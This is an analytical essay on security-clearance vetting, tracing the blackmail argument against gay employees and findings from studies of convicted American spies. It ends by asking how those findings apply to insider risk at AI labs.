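In Canada the Royal Canadian Mounted Police did most of the investigating, and by the late 1960s it had files on about 9,000 known or suspected gay people. The government also looked for the quick test that Senator Smith had asked about. In the early 1960s it backed Frank Robert Wake, a psychologist at Carleton University, who tried to detect homosexuality by showing people pictures and measuring whether their pupils widened. The Mounties called his apparatus the fruit machine. It never worked, and officials abandoned it in 1967. The military kept forcing out gay members until 1992, when Michelle Douglas, an officer who had lost her clearance and then her job, won her legal challenge.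 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau apologized for the whole campaign in 2017.

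## The blackmail argument and what the record shows

Officials who kept denying clearances to gay people after 1975 usually cited the risk of blackmail. People make the same argument today about debt, affairs and drug use. It has some basis, since foreign intelligence services have threatened people with exposure and some gave in.

As a case for keeping gay people away from secrets, the argument needs four premises:

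1. The person has a secret they badly want to keep.
2. A hostile service can discover it.
3. The person would betray secrets rather than report the approach.
4. Excluding everyone with the trait lowers the risk more than any milder measure would.

The blackmail argument requires that a person has a secret, that someone discovers it, and that the person would give in to threats. A blackmailer has nothing to expose if the person is openly gay, and gains nothing if the person goes straight to a security officer. Even if some gay people meet all three conditions, it doesn't follow that a government should exclude all gay people. That depends on what else the government could do, which officials in the 1950s seldom asked.

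### Redl, the standard example

In 1950, Senator Hoey's subcommittee used Alfred Redl, an Austrian officer who had died in 1913, as its example of blackmail. Redl ran counterintelligence for Austria-Hungary and sold its secrets to Russia. *Use of Homosexuals by Intelligence Services*, a CIA memorandum to prepare the agency's director for the Senate inquiry, recounts his case. In its version, the Russians noticed that Redl never kept company with women, and a newspaper boy told them that Redl had made advances to him. They hired a second newspaper boy, who lured Redl to a hotel in the Tyrol, where the Russians caught the two together. To avoid exposure, Redl gave them Austria's mobilization plans and the names of its agents.

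Historians who have since worked in archives in Vienna and Moscow give a different account. Beer (2022) sums up their work in *Alfred Redl* and concludes that Redl spied because of greed and debts. On an officer's pay he kept several apartments, two cars, horses and servants, and by 1913 he owed more than 100,000 crowns. He also offered his services to Italian intelligence for cash, which no Russian blackmailer would have made him do. Other officers knew about his relationships with men, and the upper ranks of Austrian society were fairly tolerant of them. In 1907 the Russian military attaché in Vienna described him in a report as "a lover of women", which would be an odd mistake if Russia controlled him through his homosexuality.

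Beer treats the blackmail story as disproved, which may go slightly too far, because the attaché might not have known how a predecessor recruited Redl. Beer also thinks Redl may have been passing secrets for 12 years, yet the large payments started only in 1907, so his motive in the early years is less clear. At least one lover does seem to have blackmailed Redl, but for money, which would have given Redl another reason to sell secrets. Still, greed explains most of what we know about him, and his case doesn't prove that gay officials give in to blackmail.

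The CIA officials admitted that their files held few other documented cases suitable for citing. They said that Soviet security officers in Moscow routinely photographed gay diplomats and then threatened them, and that this had worked several times, but the officials had no documents on those cases. Two later cases showed that they were right about the method.

### Two men photographed in Moscow

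John Vassall's case is the best example in support of the blackmail argument. He was a clerk in the naval attaché's office at the British embassy in Moscow. In 1954 officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, arranged a party at which they got him drunk and photographed him having sex with several men. They later showed him the pictures and threatened to expose him. Vassall gave them documents, first in Moscow and then from the Admiralty in London, until the British police arrested him in 1962. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

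He did have a secret, a hostile service discovered it, and he betrayed his country rather than report the approach. He also accepted the KGB's money and lived well beyond a clerk's salary, so fear may not explain all seven years of his spying. But there is no good reason to think he would have started without the photographs.

Joseph Alsop, one of the best-known newspaper columnists in the United States, fell into the same trap in 1957. The KGB photographed him with a man in a Moscow hotel room and tried to recruit him. Alsop refused, told his friend the American ambassador, and left the country. He then wrote a full account for the CIA. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover passed the story around Washington, and copies of the photographs later reached people there, but Alsop kept his column.

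Alsop had much less to lose by reporting than Vassall did, though he may also have been braver. He was rich, did not work for the government, and could go to an ambassador he knew. Vassall was a junior clerk, and reporting the approach would have meant confessing to acts that were crimes in England until 1967 and that would have ended his career. Two cases can't settle how much this mattered, but they are what we would expect if people decide whether to report based partly on what they expect to happen to them.

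Some government employees reported attempts to blackmail them. Sarbin (1991), in *Homosexuality and Personnel Security*, retells an anecdote from the head of the Pentagon's investigative service about a woman who had told nobody she was a lesbian. When foreign agents threatened to expose her, she refused to cooperate and reported them, which meant revealing her secret herself. Cases like hers rarely become public, and successful blackmail can go undetected, so nobody can calculate how often people give in.

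### Martin and Mitchell

In 1960 two NSA analysts, William Martin and Bernon Mitchell, defected to the Soviet Union and described the agency's work at a press conference in Moscow. Many people in Washington blamed the defections on homosexuality, and the NSA then dismissed 26 employees for what officials called sexual deviation.

There is no sign that anybody blackmailed either man, so the case doesn't support the blackmail argument. They said they objected to American spying, including spying on allies. Sarbin, who counted both as gay, listed their motive as unknown but thought it was probably a mix of money troubles and resentment at how the United States treated gay people. It is doubtful that they were gay, since both married women in the Soviet Union. If Sarbin was right about the resentment, the government's policy had helped to produce two defectors; otherwise, the case has little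 to do with sexuality.

### How the ban supplied the threat

In 1955 a blackmailer could threaten a gay State Department clerk with arrest, the shame of his family finding out, and the loss of his job and any other federal job. The government could do little about the family, but it wrote the criminal law in Washington, and it alone decided whether a gay employee would be fired.

By 1950, CIA officials had written that blackmail works especially well where society condemns homosexuality and the authorities enforce laws against it. They gave Nazi Germany as an example of a government that made such laws partly to have a weapon against its opponents. They also argued that gay people were vulnerable in other ways, for instance through strong emotional ties to a lover or a tendency to stick together. An obvious remedy for blackmail would have been to make exposure less harmful. Hoey's subcommittee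 instead drafted amendments to "materially strengthen" Washington's criminal laws on homosexual acts and urged agencies to be more diligent about removing gay employees, according to the U.S. Senate report.

The ban also gave loyal employees a reason not to report blackmail, even though reporting is the one response that defeats it. An employee who reported a threat had to explain what it was about, and the explanation was grounds for dismissal.

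This continued into the 1980s. In 1982 a CIA employee, called John Doe in court papers, voluntarily told a security officer that he was gay. GAO's *Security Clearances* (1995) recounts that the CIA gave him a polygraph test to find out whether he had disclosed classified information. He passed, but the agency fired him as a security risk. Other gay officers who heard about this would have learned to keep their sexuality secret.

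A ban on everyone with the trait removes only people who admit it, people the police have arrested, and people whose friends talk. Those who are good at hiding it stay, and the ban gives them a strong reason to keep hiding it. This seriously weakens the claim that exclusion lowers the risk more than any milder measure. If officials had promised that nobody would lose a job for being gay, or for reporting an approach by a blackmailer, much of the blackmailer's threat would have disappeared without any dismissals.

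Gay employees had been making a version of this point since the 1960s. In 1966 the Pentagon revoked the clearance of Benning Wentworth, an electronics technician at an Air Force contractor, and justified the policy by citing the danger of blackmail. Burroway's *Today In History, 1969* (2016) describes how Franklin Kameny, the astronomer whom the Army Map Service had fired, took on Wentworth's appeal and attacked that reasoning. In 1975 Otis Tabler, a computer systems analyst in California, became the first openly gay man to get a Secret clearance from the Pentagon office that reviewed contractors' cases, according to Tropics of Meta's *Sexual Equality* (2016). Because Tabler was already open about his sexuality, nobody could blackmail him by threatening to reveal it.

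### Sarbin, Herek and the GAO

In 1987 the Pentagon asked its personnel security research center, PERSEREC, to reexamine its rules on sexual behavior. Theodore Sarbin, a retired professor of psychology, did the work. He reviewed about 100 books and articles on law, biology, psychology and sociology, and checked them against PERSEREC's file of known spies. He did not run an experiment or survey people with clearances.

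The file covered 117 Americans who had committed or attempted espionage since 1945. Sarbin found six whom sources had identified as gay, about 5 percent. Five had volunteered, and a heterosexual friend had recruited the sixth. Their main motive was usually money. Only one, an Air Force sergeant named Raymond DeChamplain, said Soviet agents had blackmailed him. But his coworkers already knew he was gay. He was also deep in debt, and four years after he first met a Soviet agent, he offered to spy and received $3,800.

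These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The file includes only spies who were discovered, and Sarbin took his sketches of the six mostly from newspapers. As the GAO later pointed out, nobody knows how many people with clearances are gay, so we can't say whether six is more or fewer than we should expect. A defender of the ban could also argue that there were so few gay spies because the government had kept gay people away from secrets. That would explain a low number, but not why those who did spy had the same motives as other spies, when the blackmail argument predicts that they would have acted under threat.

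Sarbin also looked at how foreign services chose their targets. A 1962 KGB training manual told officers to start with Americans whose jobs gave them useful access, such as officials, scientists and engineers, and then to approach them through money or ideology. It did not single out gay people. Sarbin concluded that gay people were no greater risk than heterosexuals so long as they could safely disclose their homosexuality. In an interview with the Los Angeles Times (1989) about an earlier study, he had said, "Having a personal secret is what makes one vulnerable."

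In *Gay people and government security clearances*, Herek (1990) reviewed the social science and found that gay people were no more likely than heterosexuals to be psychologically unstable, give in to coercion or be untrustworthy. His criticisms of the policy are more useful to anyone writing vetting rules now. He said the government screened groups instead of individuals, rejected applicants for problems its own policies had created, and judged gay applicants by standards it did not apply to heterosexuals. He also raised the possibility that living with stigma may make some people better at keeping secrets. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the same facts as the blackmail argument and supports the opposite conclusion.

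Practice had already changed by the time the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, studied the question. It looked at eight agencies that issued more than 95 percent of civilian and contractor clearances, excluding the CIA's. In fiscal 1993 these agencies denied, revoked or suspended 2,526 clearances. The auditors examined 129 of these cases and found none that was based on sexual orientation. The sample was not random, and the study did not cover the CIA or the NSA. But the auditors also advertised for complaints in more than 30 gay and lesbian publications and spoke to nine lawyers who handled such cases. They found no denials after 1990, only complaints about delays and intrusive questions.

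The GAO found eight revocations from before 1991 and judged that the agencies had acted because people concealed their orientation, not because of the orientation itself. The Pentagon's rule, which was still on the books in 1995, weakens that distinction. Applicants did not have to volunteer that they were gay, but they could lose a clearance for concealing it from their employer, relatives or coworkers.

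The auditors concluded that sexual orientation had no clear link to espionage, but they reported a 1992 case in which East German agents had manipulated a gay employee who sold them secrets. According to the Pentagon's security institute, his homosexuality was one of several things the agents used, and he was also lonely and depressed. An employer could have noticed the loneliness and depression without asking about his sexual orientation.

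### *High Tech Gays* and the 1995 order

The most important court case over gay people's clearances began in 1984, when a group of Silicon Valley workers called High Tech Gays sued the Pentagon. Heterosexual applicants for a Secret clearance usually went through only a records check, but the Pentagon sent every applicant it knew to be gay for an expanded investigation and a formal ruling. One plaintiff, Timothy Dooling, got his clearance after a year, although the screening office had recommended against him. Under the heading of "sexual perversion", the office noted that he visited gay bathhouses, belonged to a gay organization and intended to tell his employer he was gay, even though telling his employer would have made him harder to blackmail.

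Dooling and the others won *High Tech Gays v. Defense Industrial Security Clearance Office* in 1987, when Henderson found no rational basis for treating gay applicants differently. The government appealed. Its lawyer, Jay Bybee, said the Pentagon had to be sure that "anyone the KGB has targeted will be able to resist its overtures", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Court Asked to Allow More Extensive Security Checks of Gays*.

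*High Tech Gays v. Defense Industrial Security Clearance Office* (Brunetti, 1990) upheld the government's position on appeal, holding that the Pentagon needed only a rational reason for its policy and that the KGB's interest in gay people was one. The evidence included a statement from Clayton Lonetree, a Marine convicted of espionage, whose Soviet contact had asked him which embassy staff were gay, drank heavily or used drugs. It also included the KGB's entrapment of a Canadian ambassador and Dooling's admission that someone had once tried to blackmail him. It made no difference to the judges whether the KGB acted out of prejudice, because it was targeting gay people even if its reasons were foolish.

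That is a fair point, but it shows only that a hostile service will look for the secret. The plaintiffs pointed to a set of forty espionage cases that included two gay spies, neither of whom had been a target of blackmail. They also counted 19 gay applicants who had been through the expanded investigation, of whom only two were turned down. Brunetti rightly called 19 too small a sample, but the Pentagon's own investigators had cleared 17 of these people individually, and a blanket ban would have excluded them all. The government's evidence included a book whose author wrote that the KGB was "not primarily interested in homosexuals because of their presumed susceptibility to blackmail". He thought the KGB was looking for unstable personalities.

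The court gave one good reason why openness might not be enough to prevent blackmail. An openly gay person might give in to protect a partner who is not open. This can happen, but it can also happen to a heterosexual whose lover is married to someone else.

The ruling allowed closer investigation of gay applicants but did not require anyone to exclude them. Judge Canby, a member of the same court, still called it "a grave error" when the full court declined to rehear the case. The extra investigation could delay a researcher's clearance for a long time, The Scientist reported in *Security Clearance Delays Hamper Gays' Careers*.

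In August 1995, President Clinton signed Executive Order 12968, which set common standards for access to classified information. Under the order, agencies may not discriminate by sexual orientation when they grant access, or treat orientation alone as evidence that someone is a risk. They may still investigate anything that could expose a person to coercion. Most of the agencies the GAO had studied already worked this way, so the order mainly made it harder for them to return to their earlier practices.

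The effects of concealment took longer to undo. Ballard and colleagues report that some CIA officers were still afraid to come out after the order, because they had hidden their orientation in earlier polygraph tests and might be punished for that. Applicants also still had to answer a question about "illegal" sexual activity, according to an account kept by GLAPN, a gay and lesbian history archive, and some states outlawed sodomy until 2003.

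### Debt, affairs, drugs, treatment and gender

The four premises still help in assessing traits other than sexual orientation. For each trait, an employer has to ask whether the danger comes from the trait itself or from hiding it.

The blackmail argument applies poorly to debt, because the people who grant clearances pull credit records and usually know about it. Debt is dangerous mainly because someone who badly needs money may decide to sell secrets, as Redl and DeChamplain did. An employer should therefore care much more about how large the debt is and whether the person is paying it off than about who knows.

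A hidden affair fits the blackmail argument much better. The secret is real, other people can discover it, and the employer's tolerance can't remove the threat that a husband or wife will find out. Yet in the 1980s the Pentagon told its investigators not to look into heterosexual conduct between consenting adults in ordinary cases. The rules quoted by Brunetti counted adultery against an applicant only if it was recent, frequent, likely to continue and harmful in the workplace. Officials had already adopted the milder approach of judging affairs case by case, and they could have done the same for gay applicants all along. Heuer (1996), reviewing sexual behavior as a security question, concluded that self-control and strength of character matter more than particular sexual practices.

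Heavy use of illegal drugs can damage someone's judgment even if everybody knows about it, and a dealer can threaten to expose a hidden habit. But an employer who rejects anyone who admits to having tried a drug at college will mostly teach applicants to lie, and the lie then becomes a more serious secret to expose than the drug use.

A few psychiatric conditions affect judgment, and a clinician can assess them. Treatment usually helps, and SEAD 4 does not count counseling against anyone. If it did, people would avoid treatment or hide it, and the employer would have more staff with untreated illnesses or secrets.

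Being transgender raises the same issue as being gay. The Pentagon's old rules listed "transsexualism" alongside exhibitionism and bestiality as possible signs of a disorder. But a person who has transitioned openly at work has no secret for a blackmailer to reveal to the employer. Julia Curlee, one of Ballard's coauthors, transitioned openly at the CIA in 2013 with the support of its leaders. A transgender employee who has told nobody may be vulnerable, and the risk is greater the more harshly the employer would react to finding out.

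### What changed in 2025 and 2026

That last point became practical in January 2025, when President Trump returned to office. He ordered an end to federal diversity programs, which he called wasteful and discriminatory, and the CIA disbanded its network for LGBT officers. A second order required agencies to treat sex as fixed and either male or female. Its stated purpose was to protect women's single-sex spaces and restore what the White House called biological truth. Transgender staff could no longer use bathrooms that matched their gender identity, and new passports had to show sex at birth. A third order barred transgender people from military service, including those whose military posts supported the CIA.

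In that third order the administration argued that living as another gender conflicts with an "honorable, truthful, and disciplined lifestyle". This is an argument about character, much like the one the NSA's security chief made in 1952 when he said that blackmail was not the real issue. Openness is no defense against it, because the administration treated openly stating a gender identity as a kind of dishonesty.

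In February 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that more than 100 intelligence employees would lose their jobs and clearances over messages in internal chat groups. She called the chats "an egregious violation of trust" and said employees had used a professional system for sexually explicit talk. Ballard and colleagues, who criticize the dismissals, say that the people dismissed were transgender officers who had discussed transgender issues in an NSA-approved chat. The Advocate's *Former CIA officers warn Trump's administration is reviving the Lavender Scare* (2026) mentions two LGBT chat groups but does not say that everyone in them was transgender.

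Officials can legitimately hold misuse of a work system against any employee, gay, straight or transgender, but they needed to look at what each person had written. If they dismissed people simply for taking part, they were judging a group, which is the first mistake on Herek's list.

Other cases are still in dispute. The Advocate reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, fired David Maltinsky, a gay trainee agent with 16 years at the bureau, three weeks before he was due to graduate. Patel said Maltinsky had shown "poor judgment" by displaying a Pride flag at his desk. Maltinsky says the FBI had given him the flag, and he is suing. The government also tried to dismiss intelligence officers who had worked on diversity programs. In July 2026 a divided appeals court upheld an order protecting 19 of them, ruling that the agencies had to follow their own rules on reassignment and appeals.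 Fifty-eight affected employees were still on paid leave that August.

Ballard and colleagues see echoes of the Lavender Scare in this. They are not neutral, since two of them helped lead the CIA network that the administration closed and the third founded it. Even so, they say that gay, lesbian and bisexual officers do not face a systematic purge, and they know of no officers whom investigators have questioned about their sexual orientation. Their strongest objection is that an officer whose passport shows one sex and whose appearance suggests another may attract attention at a foreign border, which can ruin a cover story and in some countries put the officer in danger. Here again, a government rule would create the weakness that a hostile service could use.

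## What studies of convicted spies found

The file of 117 American spies that Theodore Sarbin checked for signs of blackmail had grown to 209 by 2015. The Pentagon set up PERSEREC, which maintains the file, because of John Walker, a Navy radioman who spied for about 20 years before his arrest in 1985. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) compares the 209 spies by the period in which they started spying.

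PERSEREC's coders compiled their file mostly from newspapers, books and court papers. It includes people convicted of espionage or attempted espionage, and people who defected, died or pleaded guilty to a lesser offense when the evidence of spying was clear. It covers only American citizens, so neither Linwei Ding nor Abdulrahman Alfozan could appear in it, regardless of any court's decision.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
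| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Recruited | 49% | 36% | 41% |
| Main motive: money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Main motive: divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Main motive: grievance | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Main motive: pleasing someone | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Main motive: coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Held no clearance when they began | 18% | 28% | 43% |
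| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

"Divided loyalties" covers both ideology and attachment to another country, so a committed Communist and someone homesick for their country of birth are counted in the same row.

### Volunteers, money and coercion

In each period, at least half of the spies offered their services, most often by telephoning or walking into an embassy. A friend or relative recruited many of the rest. Foreign intelligence services recruited only 16 of the 66 people who started after 1990 and whose route into spying is known, although the usual story about espionage is that a foreign officer spots a weak person and persuades them to spy.

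Money was the most common main motive in all three periods, though divided loyalties were almost as common after 1990. Most of the 67 recent spies had more than one motive. Money played some part for 37 of them, divided loyalties for 30, a wish to please somebody for 22, grievance for 20 and a desire for recognition for 18.

Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, had at least three of these motives. He was thinking of retiring into a well-paid consulting job when he met Tai Shen Kuo, a New Orleans furniture importer who was collecting information for a Chinese official. Kuo took him to restaurants, paid for his gambling in Las Vegas and offered him a partnership in a defense consulting firm he said he was setting up in Taiwan. Bergersen believed his information was going to Taiwan. In an FBI video, Kuo tucks a bundle of folded bills into Bergersen's shirt pocket as they discuss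 a classified report. Herbig puts money first among Bergersen's motives, followed by Kuo's friendship and the prospect of a better career.

Coercion was the main motive for five of the 209 spies, all of whom began before 1980, and a lesser motive for six more. Herbig attributes the decline to the fall of the Iron Curtain, which had let Communist governments threaten people's relatives, and to the growing acceptance of homosexuality. The timing doesn't quite fit, because coercion played some part for seven spies who began before 1980 but only two who began in the 1980s, and the Berlin Wall stood until November 1989. With numbers this small, there may be no real decline to explain. Still, 11 cases out of 209 are very little support for building a vetting system around blackmail, especially since arrested spies have a strong incentive to say they were forced.

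Debt appears much more often. The coders found reports of debt trouble for 68 of the spies, a third of those in the file, and an immediate financial crisis seems to have led 16 people to spy. Few of them solved their money problems by spying. Among recent spies whose payment is known, 68 percent received nothing, in many cases because the FBI caught them before they were paid.

The rise in spies without a clearance is partly a matter of definition. Since the 1990s prosecutors have brought more cases for acting as an unregistered foreign agent and for breaking export controls, and neither crime requires classified information. Of the 62 uncleared spies across all three periods, 21 had an accomplice with access, and 10 relied on their memory of secrets they had once been allowed to see. Gwendolyn Myers worked in a bookstore and a bank and never had a clearance. For years she transcribed notes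 her husband, a State Department analyst, brought home, and she passed papers to Cuban agents by swapping shopping carts in a supermarket.

### Foreign ties after 1990

Herbig counted three kinds of foreign ties: relatives, connections (business or professional relationships and acquaintances), and cultural ties, such as speaking another country's language at home or taking part in its politics.

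| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign relatives | 53% | 24% | 46% |
| Foreign connections | 18% | 19% | 58% |
| Foreign cultural ties | 9% | 15% | 51% |

The shares of spies with foreign connections and with foreign cultural ties rose steeply, but spies who started after 1990 were less likely to have family abroad than those who started in the early Cold War. These shares are probably too low, since Herbig groups people whose ties are unknown with people who had none.

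Naturalized citizens made up 23 of the 67 recent spies, compared with 12 of 74 in the 1980s. Herbig warns against concluding that immigrants account for the growth in divided loyalties. Of the 30 recent spies who acted at least partly from divided loyalties, 13 were born in the United States.

One reason not to treat the rise as a measure of risk is that what counts as espionage has changed. Classic espionage, which means passing protected defense information to a foreign government, made up about 95 percent of cases before 1990 and 78 percent afterward. Someone who illegally exports aircraft parts to a customer abroad has a foreign business connection almost by definition, so adding export cases raises that figure even if nothing else changes.

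The other reason is that foreign ties became more common among people who never spied. Herbig suggests that more people with such ties now hold sensitive jobs. Researchers can't tell whether a cousin in Shanghai makes an engineer more likely to steal without knowing how many honest colleagues also have a cousin there, and PERSEREC's file doesn't include people who never spied.

### How long after hiring

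The best figure on how many insiders arrive already intending to do harm comes from a 2013 study of insider cases by the British government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI). NPSA, the agency that replaced CPNI, still quotes the study's finding that 76 percent of cases were self-initiated and only 6 percent were deliberate infiltration. In the typical case, someone who already had the job saw an opportunity. The remaining 18 percent presumably includes employees recruited by outsiders.

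The ages in the American file are consistent with this. Just over half of those who began spying after 1990 were 40 or older, and only 16 percent were in their twenties. Age is a poor substitute for years on the job, though, since a 45-year-old may be a new hire. Individual cases also vary widely. Aldrich Ames had worked at the CIA for about 23 years when he began selling secrets in 1985, while Robert Hanssen had been at the FBI for about three when he began.

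Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army lieutenant colonel working as a military contractor in Hawaii, was 59 when he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference. They became lovers, and he began answering her research questions with classified information. He reported the contact, as his clearance required, but changed her name to a man's. An investigation at the start of his career could not have found the relationship, because it began so late. The disclosure form did mean that he had to lie in writing to hide it.

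Ana Montes is the important exception. She spied for Cuba for about 17 years and became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top Cuba analyst. Marta Velazquez, a fellow graduate student already working for Cuban intelligence, recruited her in the mid-1980s. In March 1985 the two secretly traveled to Cuba for training that included practice polygraphs. Both then built careers in government. Infiltrators like them may be only a few percent of cases, but a count of cases gives Montes the same weight as a clerk who sold one document.

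### Project Slammer

In the 1980s, US intelligence agencies sent researchers into prisons to assess convicted spies and find out what they had been thinking. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) described the aim as understanding and deterring espionage.

The researchers called the polygraph the most consistently effective security measure and said that the other security procedures were "not viewed as obstacles to espionage". Maschke (2003), in *Project Slammer*, a post on a website that opposes polygraph testing, objected that the polygraph had not caught a single convicted spy. Ames, for example, passed two polygraph tests while he was working for Moscow. Both statements can be true, because a test that catches nobody may still deter people. But interviews with convicted spies are poor evidence of deterrence, because they leave out anyone the polygraph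 deterred.

Outsiders had little chance to check the researchers' conclusions with the prisoners. A declassified CIA memorandum, *Project Slammer*, records that an official wanted "a subtle control over interviews" the prisoners gave to others, but conceded that the prisoners had the right to speak to anyone they liked.

Another weakness of interviews is that people who have been caught tend to explain their actions in a flattering way. Ames said his original reason was a debt of $50,000. Later he said he had wanted the money because it showed he "was not a failure". A psychiatrist, David Charney, interviewed three other spies, including Hanssen, and concluded that an intolerable sense of failure usually lies beneath the wish for money. Ames's later explanation fits that conclusion, but many middle-aged people feel the same way and have never stolen anything, and three interviews can't show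 what sets spies apart from them.

### The critical path, with Ames as the example

The best-known attempt to turn such cases into a method is the critical-path model, which Eric Shaw, a clinical psychologist and former intelligence officer, and Laura Sellers set out in a CIA journal in 2015. In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, they argue that people who harm their organizations usually pass through four stages, roughly in order, and that the risk grows as the factors accumulate.

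**Predispositions** are what a person brings to the job: a psychiatric or medical problem that affects judgment, difficulty getting along with people, a record of breaking rules, risky associates, or unusual travel. Ames grew up with an alcoholic father, had been arrested three times by his early twenties, and had failed out of college. He had alcohol-related violations both before and after he joined the CIA. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of 24 convicted spies in which 20 had difficulties with alcohol. Nine of the 24 reported drinking more while they were spying, so the spying may have caused some of the drinking.

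**Stressors** are events that put pressure on those weak points, such as a death, a divorce, a bad review or a debt. In the years before he approached the Soviets, Ames had marital, professional and financial problems at once. Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that most people get through such a period without committing a crime, but they argue that stress is more dangerous for someone who already has the predispositions.

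**Concerning behaviors** are signs that colleagues or managers could notice, such as security violations, quarrels, unreported travel or money with no obvious source. Ames drank heavily at work, and in 1989, while on a government salary, he paid $540,000 in cash for a house. Spies often give themselves away like this, but Herbig found reports of unexplained wealth for only 44 of the 209.

Colleagues who notice something may also keep it to themselves. When pollsters asked Americans in 1994 what people should do if they saw a coworker break security rules, about half favored reporting it at once and half favored talking to the coworker first. In practice, hardly anyone reported a coworker. In later discussion groups, employees said they would report a colleague who kept classified papers at home, because they could see the connection to security. They were less willing to report drinking or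 a troubled marriage.

**A poor organizational response** is the last stage before the act. Managers may ignore the signs, investigate badly, or treat the person so harshly that they make things worse. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 1994 report on Ames reprints an internal CIA memorandum from December 1990 that described the central clue, his unexplained wealth. By then he had been selling secrets for more than five years. The FBI arrested him on February 21, 1994, more than three years after the memorandum was written (House Intelligence Committee, 1994).

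His case also blurs the order of the stages. Ames's drinking and debts came before the crime, and a manager who acted on them would have been predicting. The house came afterward, bought with Soviet money, and a manager who asked about it would have been detecting something that had already happened. Detection is far easier to justify, since it starts from a fact that needs explaining and the employee can explain it. (An inheritance, for instance, leaves records.)

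An overly harsh response matters just as much to a company. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company, and he said afterward that he did it because security staff had treated him rudely and humiliated him. In one study they cite, former employees who had been dismissed committed more than 80 percent of the sabotage against critical computer systems.

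### Does the model pick out spies?

Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established". The figures they rely on come almost entirely from offenders. In one study, 92 percent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they gave any secrets to a foreign government. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a poor review, a stressful office or trouble with a colleague was enough to count, and most employees probably have at least one such experience during their careers.

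Shaw and a colleague have since reported a pilot comparison that scored three groups on the model's risk factors. Employees in good standing averaged 14.8, employees referred for investigation averaged 27.0, and known offenders from old files averaged 51.7. The groups are in the right order, which is encouraging, but averages don't show how many honest employees scored as high as an offender. The score is also mostly a sum of everything found, and investigators go through a person's whole life after an arrest, while nobody has interviewed the neighbors of an employee in good standing. Some of the gap between 14.8 and 51.7 may therefore reflect how thoroughly each group was investigated. A fair test would investigate all three groups equally thoroughly and keep the scorers from knowing who had offended.

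Shaw (2024) describes later additions to the model, including mergers, changes of leadership, the COVID-19 pandemic, conflict between an employee's social identity and the employer's norms, and immaturity. He calls these useful hypotheses, and each probably did matter in some case. But everyone went through the pandemic, so it can't help distinguish employees who will steal from those who won't. Shaw also runs a company that sells training in the method, so it would be better for someone else to test it, though his commercial interest is no reason to dismiss it.

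Some of the predispositions are worrying, given how officials used such lists in the 1950s. Shaw and Sellers list "gender identity disorder" among the psychological issues of Chelsea Manning, the soldier who gave a vast number of classified documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. American psychiatrists had replaced that diagnosis two years before the article appeared. Shaw and Sellers also mention that Montes spent summers with her family in Puerto Rico, a US territory, and that her father spoke up for its independence. An analyst who already knows that someone was convicted can find significance in nearly any fact about them, and tends to notice the facts that make that person different from the analyst.

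The model is more useful for deciding what to do about an employee who is visibly in trouble. If a manager helps with a debt, or dismisses someone politely and closes their accounts the same day, being wrong about whether that person would have stolen anything does little harm.

### Only the spies who were caught

All these studies, like the file when Sarbin used it, cover only spies who were caught, so careless spies are overrepresented. Many of the 1980s spies in the PERSEREC file were young servicemen trying to make money, and 39 percent of that decade's spies were intercepted before they passed anything. A patient professional who lives modestly and never quarrels at work is less likely to be caught, and so less likely to appear in the file.

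This also affects the trends, because it can take decades to expose a successful spy. Ben-Ami Kadish, an Army engineer, passed documents to Israel from 1979 to 1985, and the FBI arrested him in 2008. Velazquez's indictment became public in 2013, 30 years after Cuba recruited her. Herbig calls it heartening that the share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37 percent to 18 percent. It may be, but long careers are bound to look rarer in the most recent period than they really are, because someone who started in 2005 and was still spying undetected in 2015 is missing from the data.

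The same bias could distort the findings on motive. Investigators can trace money through bank accounts, and sudden wealth attracts attention, so a spy who acts from conviction and takes no payment leaves less evidence. Coders also had to infer motives from press accounts, a judgment Herbig describes as subjective.

The missing comparison group is the more serious problem for anyone writing vetting rules. A third of the spies reportedly had trouble with debt, but the studies don't show how common such trouble is among all cleared employees. Debt would be a useful warning sign if the rate among all cleared employees were 5 percent, but not if it were also a third. Even when a trait is more common among spies, most people who have it will be innocent, because spies are so rare.

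### From government spies to AI engineers

Most people in the PERSEREC file worked for the government or the military and earned government pay. An engineer at a leading AI lab may be worth millions of dollars, as Xuechen Li's alleged stock sale at xAI suggests. Pressing debt, the most common money problem in the file, should be rarer among these engineers, and a credit check will usually find nothing.

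Money is still a motive, since Ames wanted it partly for what it proved about him. But the motives that have grown since 1990, recognition and the wish to please someone, don't depend on being poor. Kuo won Bergersen over by offering him a more important job. He had used a similar approach on James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer whose new consulting business had only one client. Fondren wrote papers for a supposed academic in Hong Kong, at $800 to $1,500 each, and continued after he returned to the Pentagon with a Top Secret clearance. AI researchers are often invited to consult, advise and lead new projects, and nearly all of these invitations are honest. An employer would learn more about this kind of approach by asking staff to disclose paid outside work than by pulling credit reports.

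Private engineers also have less reason to feel that sharing is betrayal. John Reece Roth, a retired physics professor running a laboratory that developed technology for Air Force drones, let graduate students from China and Iran work on it after being warned that this was illegal. He received a four-year sentence. AI researchers come from the same academic culture, in which people publish results and hire the best student available, and someone can break the rules without having a handler or a grudge. An engineer who takes code to a nearby rival company may not think of himself as a traitor, since he isn't betraying a country.

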